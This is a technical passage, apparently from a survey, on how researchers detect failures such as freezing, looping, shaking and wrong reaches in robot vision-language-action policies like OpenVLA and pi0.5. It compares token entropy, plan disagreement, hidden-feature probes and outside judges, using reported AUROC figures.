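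OpenVLA starts afresh after seven tokens, so its token-by-token conditioning affects only one movement. In π0-FAST, this conditioning covers a whole chunk of movements, so the finer details have to fit the overall shape that the first tokens set.

A policy that also receives its earlier actions can carry a mistake much further. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain the problem in *Shaking the foundations* using two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from the expert but doesn't know the location gives each box a probability of 0.5. Once the model has chosen box 1, the correct probability of finding a prize there is still 0.5, but the model predicts one with certainty. It treats its own guess as if the expert had made it, and the expert never opened box 1 without finding a prize.

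Write $\theta$ for the hidden fact, $a$ for the action and $o$ for what the model then observes. The two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The notation $do(a)$ marks an action that the model chose itself. Such an action gives no evidence about where the prize is, so the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ disappears.

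The same mistake can make a robot policy more confident as it repeats an error. Suppose a tool is initially equally likely to be in the left or the right drawer, and the camera image then favours the right one by 4 to 1. The left drawer now has a probability of 0.20. Demonstrators who knew the tool was on the left moved left in 95% of steps, and those who knew it was on the right moved left in 5%. If the policy moves left and counts its own move as evidence, that evidence favours the left drawer by 19 to 1 and raises its probability to 0.83. A second move to the left raises it to 0.99, although the correct value is still 0.20.

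Ortega and colleagues note that the problem shrinks when observations reveal the task, because the model then doesn't need to infer it from its own actions. A written instruction gives a VLA much of this information. The problem remains when the demonstrators knew something the policy can't observe, such as the contents of a closed drawer. Their paper offers theory and small examples and doesn't measure how much the effect contributes to robot failures.

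OpenVLA's only observation is the current image, so it can't treat a list of its past actions as evidence of where the tool is. But the image shows the effects of those actions. If demonstrators always reached into the left drawer after opening it, an open left drawer may lead OpenVLA to reach in confidently, whether or not the tool is there. However, OpenVLA can't accumulate evidence across steps, so a second move to the left adds to the effect only if the arm's new position more strongly suggests that the tool is on the left.

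### Motionless steps and frozen arms

A policy without memory can freeze permanently because of a very short pause in its demonstrations. The OpenVLA developers encountered this with the original version of BridgeData V2, where every demonstration began with a motionless step. Policies trained on those steps often predicted no movement and got stuck. The developers mostly fixed this by removing the first step of each demonstration.

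One motionless step at the start of each demonstration is enough to cause freezing, because the image is still the same at the second step. Half the training examples for that image then show no movement, while the other half are divided among many directions and speeds, so standing still can be the most probable single action. OpenVLA outputs the most probable token, so the arm stays still, the next image is the same, and the model outputs the same token again. If it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the arm would start moving after two steps on average, but it would also make some unlikely movements elsewhere.

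Before training on LIBERO, OpenVLA's developers removed every step in which the arm barely moved and the gripper command stayed the same. They found that when these steps were left in, OpenVLA imitated them and froze indefinitely in certain positions.

A frozen policy's confidence depends on how long the demonstrators paused. If they paused for one step before moving, the first token might get a probability of only 0.5, and averaging over all seven tokens can hide that uncertainty. If they paused for 19 steps, standing still gets a probability of 0.95 from the start. In both cases, the probabilities and their entropy then stay constant for the rest of the rollout, at least in a simulator where a motionless scene produces identical images.

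Policies that output movements in chunks can get past a short pause, because the chunk also contains what the demonstrator did afterwards. But they can still freeze. Cowling's diffusion policy hardly ever left its rest position after training on recordings that began with a pause.

Removing motionless steps from the demonstrations doesn't prevent all freezing, since OpenVLA's released LIBERO versions were trained on the filtered demonstrations and still froze. One possible cause is slow, careful movement. Suppose that near a handle, each of the six dimensions of the hand's movement is zero in 60% of demonstrated steps, independently of the others. The hand is then completely still in only $0.6^6$, or about 5%, of those steps. But zero is the most probable value for every dimension, so a policy that always picks the most probable value never moves. Autoregressive generation should prevent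 this, because the sixth token depends on the first five, but this works only if the network has learned that a sixth zero rarely follows five others.

### Loops and shaking

A loop is like a freeze, except that the robot cycles through several positions instead of staying in one. If a policy without memory misses a grasp and tries again when the object hasn't moved, it will probably fail in the same way. A person would remember the failed attempts and change her approach.

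When a policy repeats a failed grasp, each movement may closely match a demonstration. The policy lowers the gripper, closes it, lifts it and opens it again, and only the number of repetitions is unusual. Token probabilities describe one movement at a time, so they could stay in the normal range on every attempt. A policy with access to its history could count its attempts, but if it treats its own past actions as a demonstrator's, a series of failed grasps may make another one more likely.

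A robot arm can shake for two reasons, which should produce different token probabilities. An arm halfway between two objects may go back and forth because "left" and "right" are almost equally probable and tiny changes in the image decide between them. The entropy of the token distribution should then be high. The arm may also shake because it overshoots. If it is 1 cm to the left of its target and the most probable movement is 2 cm to the right, it ends up 1 cm to the right of the target and has to come back, and both movements can have a probability of 0.95.

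The mix of causes may vary between tasks, since Tang and colleagues gave more weight to entropy during shaking on only two of the four suites. But they tuned the weights to separate failures from successes, so the weights are only indirect evidence about what happens when an arm shakes.

### Entropy during drift and freezing

Researchers have recorded OpenVLA's entropy throughout its rollouts but don't appear to have reported it separately for frozen or drifting arms. Averages give some indication of it, because failed rollouts run to the time limit and a long freeze should therefore largely determine their mean entropy. For example, if a rollout has 150 normal steps at an entropy of 0.5 followed by 350 frozen steps, its mean entropy would be 0.85 if the frozen steps have an entropy of 1.0, but 0.29 if they have an entropy of 0.2.

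Tang and colleagues found that mean entropy had an AUROC slightly below 0.5 on LIBERO-10. *SAFE* describes frozen or shaking arms in most of OpenVLA's failures on the same suite, in rollouts with nearly the same success rate. If most of those arms had high entropy for hundreds of steps, the AUROC should have been well above 0.5, so many of them probably had ordinary or low entropy. This comparison combines two separate sets of rollouts, and it can't exclude a mixture of very uncertain and very certain freezes.

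In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) looked at the moments before OpenVLA failed. They covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut success on five LIBERO-10 tasks from 57 to 17 out of 100 attempts. Software marked the failure at the first wrong object, drop or stall, or at the time limit if it detected none. At each step, the researchers shifted the image slightly at random several times and measured how much OpenVLA's actions varied.

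This variation didn't rise before the failures. It distinguished the last 15 steps from other steps of the same failed rollouts with an AUROC of 0.496. A probe of the hidden features reached 0.972, but on starting positions it had already been fitted to. The variation measures sensitivity to small shifts, which is different from token entropy. The comparison also used only failed rollouts with a covered image, so OpenVLA may have been unsure from the beginning. Mahato and Ren didn't check the software's failure times by hand.

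In other cases uncertainty does rise. OpenVLA's mean entropy worked well as a warning on Spatial, so entropy must often have been raised long enough during failures there to affect the average. OpenVLA's confidence also stayed low after the robot knocked over the wine bottle, and π0-FAST's entropy crossed an alarm threshold more often in failed rollouts than in successful ones.

Flow-matching policies show a similar split when entropy is measured from sampled movements instead of tokens. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) tested two such policies, π0.5 and X-VLA, on six real tasks. It compared the entropy of 32 sampled movements with the distance of the policy's hidden features from those of its training data, and scored each measure by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. For π0.5, sampled entropy did better on a kitchen task (0.95 against 0.62)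 and much worse on a drawer task (0.31 against 0.69).

Seligmann and colleagues also measured whether each new chunk of movements agreed with the part of the previous chunk that the robot hadn't yet executed. This worked well on tasks where the arm became jerky, as in the kitchen. Feature distance tended to catch more failures where the policy retried an action endlessly or fell back on a default movement that didn't suit the scene. They name "confidently stopping" as a failure that both measures could miss, but don't report how often it happened.

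For OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, a brief rise in entropy followed by low entropy while the arm is frozen would best fit the averages. Entropy in the highest 70-step window predicted failure much better than the overall mean. The policy may have high entropy for a few seconds as the arm drifts off course, then reach a position where it gives staying still a high probability. However, failed rollouts are longer, which could also explain much of the window's advantage, so this sequence remains a guess until someone checks how entropy changes around the moment the arm stops.

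## Which failures leave a trace, and where

A robot arm that freezes halfway through a task may leave no trace in its policy's token probabilities, even though an observer can see that it has stopped. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) divides failures into two groups. In an erratic failure, the robot's plan keeps changing. In a failure of task progress, like this one, the plan stays consistent but doesn't accomplish the task, as when the robot stalls, drifts away or puts an object in the wrong place.

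### Changing plans and stalled tasks

Their experiments use diffusion policies, which have no token probabilities. Such a policy predicts a chunk of future movements, executes the first part and then predicts again from a new image. If it predicts 16 movements and executes 8, it makes two predictions for each of the other 8. The first detector, called STAC, measures how far the two predictions differ. A good policy may pass an obstacle on either side, so two single samples could differ without anything being wrong. STAC therefore draws many samples each time and compares the distributions. Its score is a running total:

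$$\eta_t=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D\left(\bar\pi_{ik},\,\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\right),\qquad t=jk$$

Here $k$ is the number of movements executed between predictions, $\bar\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the older and newer distributions over the shared movements, and $D$ is the distance between them. An alarm goes off when the total exceeds a limit that 95% of successful calibration rollouts stay below.

The second detector is a general vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, that classifies whether the robot is making progress. Its input is a video of the rollout so far, a description of the task and the elapsed time. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, a delay Agia and colleagues accept because a stalled robot rarely needs an immediate stop.

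On a simulated box-closing task where most failures were erratic, STAC caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms in 6% of the successes. The vision-language model caught 77%, with 9% false alarms. In tests that mainly produced failures of progress, STAC caught only 44%. Adding the vision-language model increased this to 93%, but also increased the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. When a real robot had to push a chair, STAC caught eight of ten failures and the vision-language model caught nine. Together they caught all ten and raised one false alarm in ten successes.

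The paper calls failures of progress confident, but it measures consistency, which doesn't establish high token confidence.

*SAFE* tested STAC on π0-FAST, a token policy. On unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, STAC reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for the best token score. This fits the unstable movements that *SAFE* describes as typical of π0-FAST's failures there. For the flow-matching policy π0, STAC reached only 0.48, but a simpler version that compares single samples reached 0.69, so STAC's poor result may be partly due to using only ten samples, whereas Agia and colleagues drew 256. Neither version works for OpenVLA, which predicts one movement at a time and so has no overlapping predictions to compare.

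### A detector that reads hidden features

For OpenVLA, the *SAFE* team looked inside the network. At each step, their detector takes the vector of activations $e_t$ from the final layer, just before the network converts them into token scores. A small network $g$ rates each vector, a function $\sigma$ squeezes the rating into the range from 0 to 1, and the running total is the risk score:

$$s_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

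The detector was trained on seven LIBERO-10 tasks to raise its score in failed rollouts and lower it in successful ones. On the three remaining tasks, it reached an AUROC of 0.73, while OpenVLA's token scores had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.54. A version that replaces the detector's running total with a recurrent network reached 0.72.

The final step of the network explains how its features can contain a sign of failure that its confidence lacks. OpenVLA's final vector for one token has 4,096 entries. The score of bin $k$, before normalisation into a probability, is a weighted sum $w_k\cdot e$. Suppose the vector changes by $\Delta$. The relative probabilities of the bins stay exactly the same if

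$$(w_k-w_1)\cdot\Delta=0\qquad\text{for } k=2,\dots,256$$

Keeping the choice among bins unchanged imposes 255 conditions on the vector's 4,096 numbers, so the vector can still change in at least 3,841 independent directions. If one of those directions encodes "the gripper is empty", a detector can read it while the token probabilities remain those of a full gripper.

This shows that such a gap is possible, but not that it explains OpenVLA's result. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a network on action probabilities, and its results, like those of Godwin's retraining, suggest that much of the sign of failure does reach the output, even though it doesn't show in the level of OpenVLA's original confidence.

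Single rollouts give some idea of what the *SAFE* detector responds to. On a real Franka arm controlled by π0-FAST, the detector raised an alarm after the arm froze in one attempt and after an object slipped from the gripper in another. In simulation, when a robot controlled by π0-FAST dropped a pot, the policy's features moved into a region shared by failures from many tasks. *SAFE* interprets this region as general knowledge of failure. A simpler explanation is that π0-FAST's failures look alike because its arm often leaves the camera's view.

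### Task identity and elapsed time

A detector could reach 0.73 without recognising any mistakes. Nothing has gone wrong yet at the first step of a rollout, but the *SAFE* training labels mark every step of a failed rollout as a failure. A detector can learn from those early steps only which scenes and starting positions tend to end in failure. Park and colleagues also criticise the labelling because it counts good movements before a late mistake as failures.

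Testing on unseen tasks rules out the simplest version of this objection, in which the detector memorises the failure rate of each training task. Other detectors do seem to have this problem. Park and colleagues measured how far OpenVLA's features lay from stored examples. With cosine distance to the nearest neighbours, balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 on seen tasks to 0.64 on unseen ones. With Mahalanobis distance, it fell from 0.67 to 0.51, which is close to guessing. The *SAFE* detector's AUROC for OpenVLA was the same on seen and unseen tasks, though for π0-FAST it fell from 0.90 to 0.80.

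Task difficulty is harder to rule out. If three unseen tasks had success rates of 80%, 50% and 20%, a detector could give every rollout of a task the same score, with higher scores for harder tasks, and still have an AUROC of 0.77 over all three tasks together, counting ties as half. It couldn't distinguish failed from successful attempts at any one task. This calculation doesn't show that *SAFE* works this way, because a real detector would have to estimate the difficulty of a task it had never seen, perhaps from how crowded the scene is. An AUROC computed separately within each task would settle the question.

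Elapsed time matters less for *SAFE* than its use of a running total suggests, because all rollouts of a task are cut to the length of the shortest one. The number of steps can still distinguish long tasks from short ones, so the objection about task difficulty remains.

STAC's running total has no such cut-off, so a robot that runs until the time limit has longer to exceed the alarm threshold. Even so, 56% of the failures of progress never set off the alarm. If those attempts lasted longer than the successes, their plans must have been steadier, on average at each step, than those of successes whose totals came close to the threshold.

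Park and colleagues changed the training so that the detector has to look for the moment of failure. For each pair of a failed and a successful rollout, one part of their loss compares only the highest scores:

$$\max\left(0,\;m-\max_t s_t^{\text{fail}}+\max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\right)$$

The margin $m$ sets how far the peak score in the failed rollout should exceed the peak in the successful one. A second part finds the sharpest rise in the failed rollout's score and makes the average after that point higher than the average before it. In experiments that included OpenVLA and two flow-matching policies, this improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7 percentage points over the best earlier trained detector. The alarms also came close to the moments human annotators had marked as the start of failure. That timing is the best evidence against both objections, because a detector of hard tasks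 would give a high score from the beginning, and a step counter would raise its alarm at about the same time in every rollout.

### The target's position inside the network

Some probes predict a specific fact instead of a general risk of failure. In *ProbeAct*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no token probabilities, to predict the locations of relevant objects. The probe takes features from the network's eighth layer, at the positions that process the camera image. They trained it on 50,000 examples, using true object locations from the simulator.

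They then ran 300 simulated episodes with rearranged objects and measured how far the probe's prediction and the gripper's position when it first closed were from the target. In successful episodes, the probe was off by 3.4 cm and the gripper by 7.8 cm. In failed ones, the gripper closed 34.9 cm away, while the probe was off by 10.4 cm according to the results table, or 12.4 cm according to the text. In these failures, the arm reached for a distant part of the table even though the network contained a much better estimate of the target's position.

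These distances suggest that a monitor could detect a wrong reach without outside knowledge of where the target is, by raising an alarm when the gripper is far from the probe's prediction. If the figures are means, the average gap between the two must have been at least 22 cm in failed episodes and at most 11.2 cm in successful ones. The alarm could work however confident or consistent the policy was.

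Zhang, Park and colleagues' measurements support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the fault lies exclusively in the part of the network that produces movements. The probe's error tripled in failed episodes, so the target's location had also become less clear, and a gripper sent to a point 10 cm from a cup would usually miss it. The image contains the target's location, so finding it at the image positions of an early layer shows mainly that the network hasn't discarded it. The probe also lists the relevant objects in no fixed order, so it doesn't show whether the network had singled out the one to grasp.

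*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) has more direct evidence on that point, from a policy that generates movements in a separate action module. The target's position became readable at the instruction's words between layers 12 and 21, which suggests that the network had connected the name to a place. The readout was less accurate in the action module, which receives the target's position only through the vision-language part. Zhang and colleagues also found that π0.5 often attends to a moved object without reaching for it, so it is plausible that some policies lose the target's position between locating an object and reaching for it. Zhang and colleagues' attention measurements showed no comparable sign in π0-FAST, the one token policy they tested, so a similar probe might find little there.

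*ProbeAct* uses simpler evidence to detect missed grasps. It treats a grasp as empty if the fingers close completely, or if the hand rises while the probe's estimate of the object's position doesn't change. It then pushes the arm back and lets the policy try again. If the robot fails twice in the same place, it steers the arm away from there. With *ProbeAct*, success on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes, rose from 69.6% to 74.1%. On the Goal suite, the method turned 151 failures into successes, but subtracting the reported groups from the total leaves 73 tasks that the policy completed on its own but not with the intervention.

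*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) also builds a runtime monitor from the internal activations of a flow-matching policy, π0.5, using only linear probes.

### Unfamiliar features and disagreeing actions

Failed rollouts are expensive to collect, so some detectors learn only from successful ones or from the demonstrations. Seligmann and colleagues combine their two scores for flow-matching policies, feature distance and agreement between successive plans, into one detector. If the final-layer features of the training data have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the distance of new features $f$ is

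$$(f-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)$$

The first score gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary. In a flow-matching policy, the features also depend on the random starting noise, so the method uses the same noise every time. The second score resembles STAC but uses only one sample and divides the difference between predictions by the speed of the movement. A 1 cm change of plan therefore raises the score more during a slow insertion than during a fast reach. The method raises an alarm if either score exceeds its limit.

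The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for π0.5 on real tasks. Values are comparable only within a row because the share of failures differs between tasks.

| Task | Disagreement between plans | Unusual features | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Drawer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Stack T | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
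| Mixer | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Seligmann and colleagues recommend the combination as the most reliable choice across tasks. For π0.5 on these six tasks, though, disagreement alone averages 0.83 and the combination 0.77. The feature score tends to raise alarms earlier. Seligmann and colleagues expect both scores to miss a robot that steadily ignores its instruction, because its features and plans may both look normal.

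Unusual features can also accompany a success. When Agia and colleagues changed the size of the box, detectors that flag unfamiliar images raised an alarm in every successful rollout. Keller and colleagues found a milder form of the same problem with SmolVLA, a flow-matching policy. Their uncertainty scores generally detected a type of image alteration better the more it hurt performance (rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79), but mild image noise raised some of the scores without any observed loss of success.

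Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, ask whether slightly different versions of the policy would choose the same movement. Training several versions would be expensive, so they add small random changes to the weights of an existing one:

$$W^{(k)}=W_0+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}\,A^{(k)}\big(B^{(k)}\big)^\top$$

Here $W_0$ is an original weight matrix with $d$ input dimensions, $A^{(k)}$ and $B^{(k)}$ are narrow matrices of random numbers, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the change. The original policy and four altered copies start from the same noise, and the risk score is the variance of their predicted movements. If the training data determine the right movement, small changes to the weights should hardly affect the predicted movement.

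In a real-world test, a π0.5 policy fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations with a green cup failed in 20 of 50 runs with a black one. The AUROC for detecting these failures was 0.862 for the altered copies, 0.803 for the variance of sampled movements, and 0.716 for the entropy of sampled hand positions, which is a different quantity from token entropy. With so few runs, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.06 to 0.08, so the altered copies' lead over variance could easily be due to chance.

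A detector of unusual features had the highest AUROC, at 0.948. Since the cup was black in every test rollout, its colour alone can't have separated failures from successes. The detector may have responded to unusual arm positions. All the methods took the highest score in each rollout, so longer failed rollouts may have raised every AUROC.

In LIBERO-Object scenes from the simulated LIBERO-PRO benchmark, π0.5 succeeded in 21% of attempts when object positions were changed. The AUROC was 0.484 for the variance of sampled movements and 0.428 for their entropy, so failed attempts showed no more disagreement than successful ones. The AUROC for the altered copies was a little higher, at 0.640. Lee and Har didn't sort the failures by type. But on five tasks with this kind of change, Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 closed its gripper on the moved object in only 42 of 200 episodes and usually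 returned to the object's old place. So in many of the failures that the sampled movements didn't reveal, π0.5 probably reached to the wrong place.

Lee and Har did detect other failures when they altered the weights. In one, π0.5 put a bowl where the plate had been during training. In another, it failed to grasp a bowl whose appearance had changed. In both cases, the score crossed its limit before the policy failed.

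### What an outside observer can miss

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language model specifically to judge whether a robot has succeeded at a subtask. The model compares images from before and after the subtask and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Because it doesn't read the policy's internal state, it can judge any kind of policy. The paper mainly uses it with 3D-LOTUS++, in which a language model plans the subtasks and a separate motion policy carries them out.

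The training failures are altered versions of successful demonstrations. In the simulated ones, the gripper fails to close, misses slightly, or goes to the wrong object or destination. Real recordings are harder to alter, so the failures made from them have either a rewritten instruction that doesn't match the images or a final image replaced with the first one to show no progress. The training data from real robots therefore contain no genuine missed grasps.

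On three benchmarks of real executions, the judge was right in 86%, 77% and 85% of cases. GPT-4o, without this training, scored 80%, 77% and 79%. The second benchmark has 140 subtasks recorded while 3D-LOTUS++ controlled a real arm, so the judge was wrong on about 32 of them. These accuracies combine all types of failure and include successes, so they don't measure how often the judge notices a missed grasp or a wrong object.

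The choice of images limits what an observer can detect. A pair of images can show that a cup is in the wrong place, but not whether the arm shook on the way or when it began to drift. When Agia and colleagues gave GPT-4o a single image instead of a video, it classified every successful rollout as a failure. Even with video, it missed 31% of the erratic failures with changed boxes. An observer also has to know the request to recognise that the robot chose the wrong object.

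### Signals for each type of failure

In the table, "measured" means researchers recorded the signal in failures of that type, or in a group of failures that included many of them. "Inferred" means the entry follows from the training objective or the robot's behaviour. The policy is in brackets.

| Failure | Token entropy | Disagreement between actions | Hidden features | Outside observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
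| Missed grasp | Unknown | Measured: rose in one rollout with altered weights (π0.5) | Measured: alarms in single rollouts (OpenVLA, π0) | Inferred: object stays behind when the hand rises |
| Absent object | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred: requested object isn't in view |
| Unusable instruction | Unknown | Measured for empty or meaningless text: removing it usually changes little (continuous policies) | Unknown | Inferred: visible to someone who reads the instruction |
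| Wrong object | Inferred: can be as low as in a success | Measured: no sign in sampled movements (π0.5) | Measured: target's position readable (OpenVLA-OFT), unusual features a weak sign (π0.5) | Inferred: visible to someone who knows the request |
| Drift | Unknown | Measured together with freezing: 44% caught (diffusion) | Unknown | Measured together with freezing: 93% caught with the help of STAC (diffusion) |
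| Freezing | Inferred: often ordinary or low (OpenVLA) | Measured together with drift: 44% caught (diffusion) | Measured: alarm in one rollout (π0-FAST) | Measured together with drift: 93% caught with the help of STAC (diffusion) |
| Unsteady insertion | Unknown | Measured for failures in general, often unstable: AUROC 0.85 (π0-FAST) | Measured: alarm in one rollout (π0-FAST) | Measured for erratic failures in general: 77% caught (diffusion) |

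The token entropy column contains no measurements because studies that record token probabilities rarely sort failures by type, and most studies that do sort them use policies without tokens. Comparing entries across a row can also be misleading, since they may come from different policies. A wrong reach by π0.5 that leaves no sign in its sampled movements doesn't show how π0-FAST's token entropy would change in the same scene.

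Researchers could fill part of the column without running a robot again. For OpenVLA and π0-FAST, *SAFE* recorded camera images, hidden features and tokens from the same rollouts, computed the token probabilities, and marked by hand when each failure began. Researchers would still have to watch the failed rollouts and label each one as a missed grasp, a freeze or another type. They could then compare the entropy around each marked onset with the entropy at the same stage of successful rollouts.
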